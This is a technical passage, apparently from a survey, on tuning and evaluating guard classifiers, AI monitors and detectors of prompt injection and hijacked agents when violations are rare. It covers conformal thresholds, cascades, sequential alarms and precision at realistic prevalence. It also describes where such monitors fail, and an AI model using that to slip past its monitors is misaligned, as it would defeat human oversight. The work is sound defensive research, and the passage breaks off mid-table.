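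Some of these gains may be overfitting, because Son and colleagues appear to have tuned and evaluated the thresholds on the same items. The precision targets also depend on the mix of content. If 99.9% of live traffic is benign, a system that skips every review has 99.9% precision in the skipping task. The filtering task becomes far harder, because 97.5% precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would allow only about one false positive in 40,000 benign messages. An operator can still use the method by weighting benign items more heavily in the precision formula to match live traffic, but the tuning set must then contain tens of thousands of benign messages.

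### Categories with few positive examples

Tuning a threshold for each category often goes wrong for rare categories. Lin and Lin (2023) explain why in *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*. F1 is zero if a threshold catches no positives, so any threshold that catches even one has a higher F1, however many false positives it adds. Suppose a validation set of 10,000 messages contains one self-harm message, and 699 benign messages have higher self-harm scores. The strictest threshold that catches the self-harm message has an F1 of only 0.003, but all stricter thresholds have an F1 of zero, so tuning results in a threshold that flags 7% of messages. Precision and recall have the same weakness as tuning targets, because both are zero when there are no true positives.

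An older remedy uses the highest score in the validation set as the threshold whenever the best F1 is below a preset value. Lin and Lin found that this often works by lowering the threshold below the model's default, although its inventors probably meant to raise the threshold to reduce false positives. Lowering it helps because a model that has seen few positive examples tends to score new ones too low. Lin and Lin recommend setting the threshold at the top of the range of scores that negative items receive. This makes the classifier a kind of outlier detector, and it suits guard classifiers because benign messages are plentiful.

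Chance can also make a tuned threshold too strict. Lipton and colleagues show that if scores carry no information, a threshold that flags only the highest-scoring item can look best because that item happens to be positive. This remains a risk until the number of labelled items reaches about (1 − π)/π², where π is the share of positives, or about a million items when π is 0.1%.

### Dividing one false-positive budget

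An operator may limit the total share of benign messages that the system wrongly flags without having agreed on how bad a wrong flag is. Dividing that limit equally among categories is simple, but it ignores how common and how harmful each type of violation is.

Suppose fraud and weapons requests share a false-positive budget of 1%. A million messages contain 1,000 cases of fraud with a harm of 1 each and 10 weapons requests with a harm of 1,000 each. For both categories, recall is 60% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 80% at 0.5% and 85% at 0.9%.

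| Fraud's share of the budget | Weapons' share | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 850 + 6,000 = 6,850 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 800 + 8,000 = 8,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 600 + 8,500 = 9,100 |

The best split gives most of the budget to weapons, even though fraud is a hundred times as common. In general, the operator should shift budget between categories until the last bit of it prevents the same amount of harm in each. With calibrated scores, this gives the cost rule again, in which each category's threshold, stated as odds, is a common number divided by that category's harm. The operator raises the common number until the measured rate for all categories together, not the sum of their separate rates, is within the limit. The operator needs to know only the relative harms.

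### Conformal thresholds

A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign messages in validation data may flag more in live traffic, partly by chance. Conformal calibration controls this risk without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it as follows:

1. Freeze the classifier, including its prompt.
2. Collect n messages that are known to be benign and played no part in training or tuning, and score them.
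3. For a new message, count how many of these have a score at least as high. Call this number k.
4. Calculate the p-value, (1 + k)/(n + 1).
5. Flag the message if the p-value is at most α, the chosen false-positive limit.

With n = 999 and α = 1%, the system flags a message if at most nine of the benign messages score at least as high. If a new benign message and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new message has a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking among the top ten. The chance of a false positive is therefore 1%. The count includes tied scores, which can only make the method more cautious about flagging.

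The procedure needs no examples of violations, so it works for categories with only a handful of known cases. It does need enough benign messages, because with n of them the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). A limit of 0.09%, the rate at which half of all alarms were genuine in the first example, requires at least 1,111 benign messages. The limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In tests with a limit of 1%, the actual rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for sets of 100 messages and 0.2 points for sets of 1,000. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 messages.

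A p-value is not the probability that a message is benign. It measures how unusual the score would be for a benign message, and takes no account of prevalence. Bista and colleagues attach actions to it:

| p-value | Action | Benign messages receiving this action or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | allow | no limit |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | analyst review | at most 10% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | specialist review | at most 1% |
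| 0.005 or less | automatic, reversible block | at most 0.5% |

These cutoffs allow too many wrong blocks when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, blocking 0.5% of benign messages would mean about five wrong blocks for every correct one, even with perfect recall.

### How conformal thresholds performed

Bista and colleagues evaluated the method on public collections of email. They calibrated it on 2,000 legitimate messages and tested it on 7,991 messages, about half of them spam or phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models, wrote their scores as numbers, while BERT was fine-tuned for the task. The comparison below is between the method and a threshold tuned on validation data. The target for both was a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

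| Model | Distinct scores | Tuned threshold: false-positive rate | Recall | Conformal: false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.008 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0.040 | 0.938 | 0.008 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.015 | 0.887 | 0.001 | 0.564 |

For Claude and GPT-4o, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave the same results as the tuned threshold, because neither method can separate messages that have the same score.

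Claude's tuned threshold missed its target by a factor of four. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A more likely one is that many emails shared the score at the cutoff and the tuning rule flagged all of them. If so, a tuned threshold that handled ties carefully would have done about as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that conformal calibration doesn't improve ranking, and that an ordinary threshold chosen using the test labels could match it exactly.

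Having few distinct scores is a more serious problem at the strict limits that rare violations require. When Bista and colleagues lowered the limit from 1% to 0.1%, recall fell only to 0.968 for BERT but to 0.040 for Claude, and stayed at 0.564 for GPT-4o. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o gave 105 distinct scores, compared with 33 from one run. At the 1% limit, this raised recall from 0.285 to 0.732 with almost no change in false positives, but tripled the cost. Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 0.800, but 17% of its decisions then depended on the random draw.

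The researchers also simulated a prevalence of 2%, using only BERT. The conformal threshold reduced false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, with a 95% interval of 10 to 43 for the difference. Precision rose from 0.707 to 0.776, with almost no loss of recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 0.14. BERT's high recall may be partly due to the data, because a simple classifier correctly identified which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, using only the text.

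### When the guarantee holds

Conformal calibration limits the share of benign messages that the system flags. The calculation doesn't use the number of violations or their scores, so the limit still holds under prior shift. It also holds if attackers change their methods, but recall may then fall sharply while the false-positive rate stays the same.

A change in benign traffic, however, can push the false-positive rate above its limit α, because new benign messages are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If the two distributions differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of messages), the false-positive rate can be as high as α + ε. Suppose a new group of users sends 1% of all benign messages, and most of their messages get high scores. With a limit of 1%, the false-positive rate could reach 2%, which might be tolerable,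 but with a limit of 0.1%, it could reach 1.1%, eleven times the limit. The same drift therefore causes a larger relative increase under the strict limits that rare violations require.

When the email tests used one collection of messages for calibration and another for testing, BERT wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages, exceeding the 1% limit. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1.7%. Claude stayed below 1% in both cases.

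Selective sampling can break exchangeability even when traffic is stable. If an operator calibrates only on messages that the guard has already allowed, the sample contains no benign messages with high scores, so the new cutoff will be too low. A random sample of all traffic avoids this. The few violations in such a sample do not push the false-positive rate over its limit, because their high scores raise the cutoff. However, they can make a very strict cutoff far too high, so reviewers should label the highest-scoring messages in the sample and remove the violations.

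False-positive rates on unusual benign text can vary widely between guards. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) covered Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation classifier, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The guards were tested on harmless paraphrases generated from 150 harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two sets of prompts that resemble harmful requests. At their default thresholds, they rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. These are hard negatives, so the rates for everyday messages should be much lower.

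Punjabi then set a separate conformal threshold for each prompt, assuming that a benign prompt is exchangeable with its paraphrases. This reduced the false positive rate to 11–23%, but jailbreak detection fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five guards caught only 10–14% of jailbreaks, roughly the rate at which the guards still rejected harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 did clearly better, at 42%.

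## Screening in stages

A guard that is accurate enough for rare violations may need too much compute to run on every message. A cascade uses less compute by running a lightweight classifier on all traffic and a stronger one only on the messages that the first escalates. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described such a system. In OpenAI's version, which guards against biological misuse, a fast classifier checks the topic and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response.

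Viola and Jones proposed the method in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* for tasks such as face detection, where almost no part of an image contains a face. In a later comparison, they found that a ten-stage cascade was about as accurate as a single classifier with the same number of features, but nearly ten times as fast.

### Prevalence after escalation

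Suppose 0.1% of a million messages are violations. The first stage has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The second stage catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the benign messages it receives.

| | Violations | Benign messages | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.10% |
| Escalated by the first stage | 950 | 99,900 | 0.94% |
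| Not escalated | 50 | 899,100 | 0.006% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 855 | 999 | 46% |

The second stage receives traffic with more than nine times the original prevalence of violations, so its precision is much higher than the 8% it would have on all traffic with the same error rates. The first stage multiplies the odds of a violation by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), and the second multiplies them by 90.

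The cascade's overall recall is 85.5%, because the second stage never receives the 50 violations that the first one misses. The first threshold should therefore be low. Viola and Jones set theirs so that the first stage caught every face in the validation data, although it also passed on half of the non-faces. Small losses in recall still accumulate over many stages. Ten stages that each have a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 30% give an overall recall of 90% and about six false positives per million negatives.

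These products are correct only if each stage's rate is measured on the items that reach that stage. Viola and Jones note that later stages get harder examples and have higher false-positive rates at the same recall. They trained each later stage on the false positives of the earlier ones, so that it learned from the kind of negatives that would reach it.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

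A 1% false-positive rate measured for the second stage on ordinary traffic may not hold for escalated messages, because the benign messages that the first stage escalates are mostly hard negatives.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. As a first stage, it would escalate hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger classifier, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14% of the hard negatives. If hard negatives made up two thirds of the escalated benign messages, Flash would wrongly flag about 9.5% of those messages.

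In the example, a second stage with a 1% false-positive rate on all benign traffic would wrongly flag 9,990 messages if it read everything. The cascade's precision depends on how many of those messages the first stage also escalates:

| Share of the second stage's false positives that the first stage escalates | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 999 | 46% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 15% |
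| 100% | 9,990 | 8% |

The table keeps the number of true alarms fixed at 855. If the stages also tend to recognise the same violations, the second stage has higher recall among escalated messages. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains this effect for medical tests. It could add at most 45 true alarms here, so it barely changes the precision. In the last row, the cascade is about as precise as the second stage alone, and its only advantage is that it takes less compute.

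Medical data show how strong this dependence can be. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give results for patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. Of the 129 patients without cancer who tested positive the first time, 63 (49%) tested positive again. Of the 1,170 who first tested negative, only 48 (4%) tested positive the second time. Using this test for both stages would therefore flag 63 patients without cancer, compared with the 11 expected if the two results were independent.

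Different kinds of model can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared typed decision models with language models on grading answers against written criteria. On the errors that the decision model Jev made most confidently, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Cascades with Jev first and a fast, lower-priced language model second cut costs, but they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. Grading is a different task from moderation, and violations are rarer than wrong grades, but the result is a reason to measure shared errors rather than assume that two designs fail differently.

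*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, calculates that at a prevalence of 5%, adding a second stage with independent errors raises a detector's precision from 14% to 57%, but adding one that makes the same errors as the first gives no improvement. The paper recommends a second stage that comes from another provider, uses a different kind of evidence, or is rule-based. Giving the same model two different prompts is a poor substitute.

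### Calibrating the second stage on escalated traffic

Shared errors also affect what a second-stage score means. Suppose the second stage's scores are calibrated on all traffic, and it gives a message a score of 5%. What is the chance that the message is a violation, given that the first stage escalated it?

If the two stages provide independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 9.5, and the chance is 33%. If the second stage already accounts for everything the first detects, escalation adds no information and the chance is still 5%. Most cascades probably fall in between. The prevalence correction always gives 33% because it assumes prior shift, but escalation also changes which benign messages are present.

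The remedy is to fit the correction on labelled messages from the escalated pool. To find 100 violations, the operator would have to label a random sample of about 10,600 escalated messages, compared with 100,000 messages from all traffic. Changing the first threshold changes the pool, so the operator then has to repeat the calibration. The operator still needs to audit a random sample of the messages that the first stage did not escalate. In the example, only one in 18,000 of these is a violation.

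### Anthropic's cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cascades that Anthropic developed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both check the user's request together with the response as the assistant writes it.

The earlier cascade uses two language models, the first about a third the size of the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the second model's threshold so that it alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They set the first model's threshold to catch the vast majority of known harmful examples from internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second model. The first model used about 77% of the total compute because it processed all the traffic.

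The production version replaces the first model with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run because the assistant has already computed the activations it needs. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines both logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Both stages therefore affect the final score. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the combined logit is 1.2, because the probe's strong evidence of a violation outweighs the classifier's weaker evidence against one. Averaging helps most when the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the probe and the classifier than between two separate classifiers, and the probe and classifier together performed better than either alone.

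In a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it, the production version flagged 0.05% of traffic. The corresponding figure in Anthropic's 2025 paper on the earlier system was 0.38%. But the new paper also gives results for a re-implementation of the earlier design:

| System | Flag rate on production traffic | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
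|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, re-implemented | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The flag rate fell by about a third compared with the re-implementation, not by a factor of nearly eight. The production version also flags more traffic than the previous cascade. These systems guarded different assistants at different times, so differences in traffic may explain some of the variation in flag rates. The clearest benefit is the reduction in compute.

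### What a flag rate reveals

A flag rate is easy to measure because it requires no labels. It shows how many users or reviewers the system affects, and it puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If a system flags 0.05% of traffic and violations are rare, it can't wrongly flag much more than 0.05% of benign messages.

Precision equals prevalence times recall, divided by the flag rate, so it can't be calculated from the flag rate alone. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million messages. If only ten of the million are violations, precision can't exceed 2%. If 400 are violations, it could be as high as 80%, or close to zero if the system misses most of them. A lower flag rate may mean fewer false alarms or more missed violations, and labels are needed to tell which.

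A threshold chosen to flag a given share of one dataset may flag a different share of other traffic. The single-exchange classifier's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but it flagged 0.038% of production traffic.

### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues designed their cascade so that the strong classifier reads only uncertain cases. It has two thresholds on the probe's score:

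- At or below the lower threshold, the system allows the prompt.
- Between the thresholds, Gemini decides.
- At or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt without asking Gemini.

To choose the thresholds, they start from a policy that sends every prompt to Gemini. They then let the probe classify more prompts at both ends of its scale, each time extending the end where avoiding another call adds the least error. This is more flexible than an equal margin around one threshold, which can escalate too much when the threshold is low. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a margin of 0.15 around a threshold of 0.15 escalates every score from 0 to 0.30, including those of the most clearly benign messages, while a margin of 0.05 escalates only scores from 0.10 to 0.20.

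The weighted test error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash past the best point increased the error, which suggests that the probe was right in some cases where Flash was wrong. However, the error bars are wide and overlap, and the cost curve comes from trying thresholds on the test data. The paper reports the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best point as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Either figure is consistent with a fiftieth of the cost only if those prompts were shorter than average.

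The error measure gives a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-positive rate on hard negatives. Because these weights apply to rates rather than individual errors, at a prevalence of 0.1% one missed attack counts as about 100 times as harmful as one wrongly flagged ordinary prompt, even though the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts has ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate.

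The upper threshold needs particular care when violations are rare, because messages above it skip the second check. In the million-message example, a probe that directly flagged just 0.05% of benign messages would add about 500 false alarms, half as many as the second stage produces when the two stages' errors are independent. An operator can remove the upper threshold and send all high-scoring messages to the second stage with little extra computation.

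### Human review as the last stage

Human reviewers usually have the least capacity of any stage, and their workload depends heavily on whether the automatic stages make the same mistakes. In the example, reviewers receive about 1,850 alarms per million messages if the stages' errors are independent, and about 10,850 if the first stage escalates every message the second stage would wrongly flag. At two minutes per alarm, that is about 62 or 362 hours of work. *Agentic Security* identifies human review as the main cost once a system uses its models economically.

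A final review can remove false alarms but can't recover violations that earlier stages missed. If reviewers recognise 90% of the violations they see, overall recall falls from 85.5% to 77%. Operators should measure reviewers' accuracy on escalated messages too, because these are harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

When there are more alarms than reviewers can handle, the capacity threshold described earlier determines which ones they review. The remaining alarms need their own status. *Agentic Security* recommends recording a case as "unscoreable" when the budget for the second check runs out or the check fails. If an operator instead records unreviewed alarms as benign, a staff shortage will look like an improvement in safety, and the false labels may later enter the training data.

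### Repeated checks of a conversation or account

Many systems check the same conversation repeatedly. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), guard models score the whole conversation so far each time the assistant writes a message. False alarms add up over these checks as they do over categories under an OR rule. With independent errors and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% for 20 checks and 63% for 1,000. Successive checks of one conversation share most of their text, so their errors overlap and the true figure for 20 checks is between 0.1% and 2%. False positives also add up in medical screening. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* reports an 18.2% chance of at least one false positive over ten visits, with false-positive rates of 1.4% to 4.1% per mammogram.

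As with categories, the operator can divide the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of checks, but has to know that number in advance. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring AI agents, uses a sequential test instead, because calibrated scores alone don't control false alarms over repeated checks. Applied to a guard, the test keeps a running ratio:

M = probability of the scores so far in a violating conversation / their probability in a benign conversation

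The system raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Among benign conversations, M averages 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 1%, the alarm threshold is 100. If every new score is twice as likely in a violating conversation as in a benign one, given the earlier scores, M reaches 128 after seven messages, even though no single message is strong evidence. Scores that are more likely in a benign conversation lower M.

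The guarantee requires the correct ratio for whole sequences of scores, and an operator has to estimate that ratio from labelled conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that estimates the alarm threshold from calibration data. The variant can detect more violations, but its limit on false alarms holds only with high probability. If 0.1% of conversations are violations and false alarms reach the 1% limit, precision can't exceed about 9%. Reducing α to 0.01% raises that ceiling to about 91% but requires M to reach 10,000.

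An operator could instead act on an account only after several flags. Suppose an account sends 1,000 benign messages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of three or more flags is about 8%. But a security researcher who sends the same number of legitimate questions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would almost certainly reach three. Errors were similarly concentrated in the mammography study, where women who had reported a lump had a 45.2% chance of at least one false positive over ten visits, compared with 17.2% for the others. Before suspending accounts automatically, an operator should measure false alarms per account, separately for heavy users and for people whose ordinary work resembles a violation.

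## Testing detectors at realistic violation rates

Recall and false-positive rates come from labelled tests, and most of those tests contain far more violations than live traffic does. Abbasi audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect hijacked AI agents, meaning agents that follow instructions an attacker has hidden in text that a tool returns, such as an email or web page. Attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the items in the test sets that also contained benign items. None of the evaluations varied that share.

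An operator can find out what such results mean at a lower violation rate by reweighting the existing test set, as long as its items resemble live ones.

### Restating a test at a chosen prevalence

Let π_test be the share of violations in the test and π the live prevalence. Every violation in the test keeps a weight of 1, and every benign item gets the weight

k = π_test/(1 − π_test) × (1 − π)/π

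If the test produced TP true alarms and FP false alarms, precision at the live prevalence is

TP / (TP + k × FP)

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula. It produces the same result as substituting the test's recall and false-positive rate into the precision formula.

One of Abbasi's detectors was tested on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others. It flagged about 641 of the hijacked sessions and 158 of the others, a precision of 0.80. At a prevalence of 2%, each false alarm counts about 49 times (k ≈ 49), so the 158 become roughly 7,800. Precision falls to 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision is 0.004.

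Discarding violations until the test set has the right mix gives less precise estimates than reweighting. With 825 benign sessions and a target of 2%, only 17 hijacked sessions remain, and the standard error of recall is about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 when all 831 hijacked sessions are kept. At 0.1%, less than one hijacked session would remain. An earlier version of Abbasi's study discarded attacks, and its interval for this detector at 2% was 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with an older method that discards items at random and averages the results of many runs. On card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent, the average over 1,000 runs was very close to the formula's result, but individual runs scattered around it.

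Reweighting assumes prior shift, like the correction of scores for prevalence, but a test's benign items often don't resemble live ones. Abbasi's detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, so its precision depends on how many hard negatives the test contains:

| Benign sessions in the test | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.117 |
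| 27% hard negatives, as in the actual test | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

The mix of negatives alone changes precision by a factor of three. An operator who knows the share of hard negatives in live traffic can also reweight for it. If that share were 1%, the false-positive rate would be 0.99 × 11.8% + 0.01 × 38.7%, or 12.1%, and precision would be about 0.115.

### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

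Precision describes a single threshold, so to compare detectors before choosing one, researchers use measures that cover all thresholds. The AUROC, introduced earlier as the chance that a random violation outscores a random benign item, is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. Average precision similarly summarizes the curve that plots precision against recall. To calculate it, researchers sort the items from highest score to lowest, compute the precision at each violation as if every item down to that point were flagged, and take the mean.

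Suppose a test has ten items, and the two violations rank second and fifth. Precision is 1/2 at the first violation and 2/5 at the second, so average precision is 0.45. The AUROC is 0.75, because the violation scores higher than the benign item in 12 of the 16 pairs.

Giving each of the eight benign items a weight of 10 lowers prevalence from 20% to 2.4%. Precision becomes 1/11 at the first violation and 2/32 at the second. Average precision therefore drops to 0.08, while the AUROC stays at 0.75.

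Average precision figures from tests with different prevalences are therefore not comparable. Siblini and colleagues solve this by calculating average precision with the weight k, for a reference prevalence that the user chooses. They call this adjusted version "calibrated", although it is unrelated to score calibration. In a simulation with a million items, they lowered prevalence from 50% to 0.1% while the best possible model stayed the same. Ordinary average precision fell steeply, while the adjusted version hardly changed. When they also made the task harder, the adjusted version fell smoothly, but the ordinary one fluctuated with random changes in prevalence. An operator monitoring a guard from month to month can use the adjusted version to tell whether the guard has become worse or violations have become rarer.

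The reference prevalence should be close to the live one. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of several hundred datasets. The choice of measure made little difference on the roughly balanced datasets, which were the majority, but on the four with a prevalence below 1%, the measures often disagreed about the best model. With a reference prevalence of 50%, adjusted average precision agreed more with the AUROC than with ordinary average precision, so it had lost the property that makes it useful for rare classes.

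*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, applies the same adjustment to F1:

F1 at prevalence π = 2R / (2R + F × (1 − π)/π + 1 − R)

Here R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. For Abbasi's detector, F1 falls from 0.79 on the original test to 0.14 at a prevalence of 2%.

### The dispute over precision-recall measures

Siblini and colleagues prefer precision-based measures when violations are rare. AUROC divides false alarms by the number of benign items, which is so large that thousands of false alarms barely change the score, even though each one wastes a reviewer's time or annoys a user.

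McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that average precision is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that researchers often make the claim without a citation, or cite papers that don't argue it. Their own analysis writes both measures as averages over the violations. Take each violation's score as a threshold t:

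AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t)/flag rate(t)

Unlike AUROC, average precision divides by the flag rate. The flag rate is low at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count for much more in average precision. In the ten-item example, moving the first violation from second place to first raises average precision from 0.45 to 0.70, while moving the other violation from fifth place to fourth raises it only to 0.50. Either change raises the AUROC to 0.81.

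According to McDermott and colleagues, the choice of metric should therefore depend on how the scores will be used. An operator who can review only the highest-scoring messages has good reason to care most about mistakes among those messages. For a category such as biological weapons, where the cost rule may require action at a probability of 0.1%, violations with middling scores matter as much as those with high scores, but average precision gives them little weight. Recall at the false-positive rate the operator can tolerate is more informative for such a category.

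McDermott and colleagues also show that average precision favours groups in which positives are common. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly reshuffled the scores at random in a few ways, and kept the version with the highest overall average precision. Ranking improved in the 5% group and worsened in the 1% group. When they selected by AUROC instead, it improved in both. Real datasets showed the same tendency where the groups' prevalences were far apart, but results were mixed where they were close. By the same reasoning, average precision pooled over all of a guard's categories would give more weight to improvements in the common ones, so an operator should calculate it separately for each category.

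### What rare attacks do to detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi tested five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. The first was a logistic regression on general features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tools' output. The second, also a logistic regression, added counts of each tool to those features. The third was a small neural network that used the sequence of tools, and the fourth used the full text of every step. The fifth was AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. The first four used thresholds that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, and AlignmentCheck used its own decision rule.

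| Detector | AUROC | Average precision at 10% prevalence | At 2% | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.403 | 0.152 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.523 | 0.232 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.699 | 0.382 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | 1.000 |
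| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.338 | 0.089 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |

Only the full-text detector had a precision above one half. AlignmentCheck had a higher AUROC than the behaviour detector but a much lower average precision at 2%, because it gave too many of its highest scores to benign sessions. An operator who chose between the two by AUROC would pick the one that performs worse when attacks are rare.

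Each type of session in AgentDrift was generated from its own template, and the full-text detector learned to recognise the templates, so its success is little evidence that it can detect hijacking. The string "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recordings of real models at work, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.520, barely better than chance, and every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52. A version trained on AgentDojo reached 0.996, largely by spotting a handful of fixed attack phrases.

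AlignmentCheck needed no training on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, and it ranked the AgentDojo sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930. But at a prevalence of 2%, its precision was only 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift, so precision depends on the benchmark even when the monitor and model stay the same.

Testing a detector only on tools it has already seen can also make its results look too good. Abbasi hid the names of a growing share of tools at test time to simulate an agent acquiring new ones. The detector that counted tools did better than the one that used behaviour alone until about half of the tools were new, and then did worse. When all tools were new, the tool-counting detector's false-positive rate had risen from 19.2% to 65.7%. Hiding some tool names during training largely removed the ranking problem.

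### Benign items that resemble violations

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions that override an AI system's own. Their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data. The table shows the precision of this detector and of a smaller one, DistilBERT, as injections become rarer:

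| Share of injections | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 |

These figures hold only if live benign prompts resemble those in the ordinary test, where DeBERTa wrongly flagged 1.2% of them. Shire and Kim also collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics from public conversation datasets, and wrote 600 more that deliberately resemble attacks. DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of the collected prompts and 48.1% of the written ones. If prompts like the collected ones made up 5% of benign traffic, the overall false-positive rate would be about 2.7%, and precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would fall by half.

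A stricter threshold would not help much. In one training run, 32% of the hard negatives scored above 0.9, and no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts. Temperature scaling halved the calibration error, but it cannot change verdicts at the 0.5 threshold.

Retraining DeBERTa with 419 extra hard negatives, written in the same style as the 600, reduced the share of those 600 that it flagged from 48.1% to 0.1%. The share it flagged among prompts from public datasets barely changed, falling from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who takes the hard negatives for training and testing from the same source would see only the first result and conclude that the detector no longer flags too many harmless prompts.

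The source of the negatives can also reverse a comparison between detectors. ProtectAI's detector flagged 8.3% of the public prompts and Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 23.7%, but on the written prompts the rates were 41.0% and 9.7%. Shire and Kim caution that none of these rates predicts the rate in deployment, which depends on how much security-related text an application receives.

Anthropic's first classifiers against help with chemical weapons show the same dependence on content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report these results for one system:

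| Content | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
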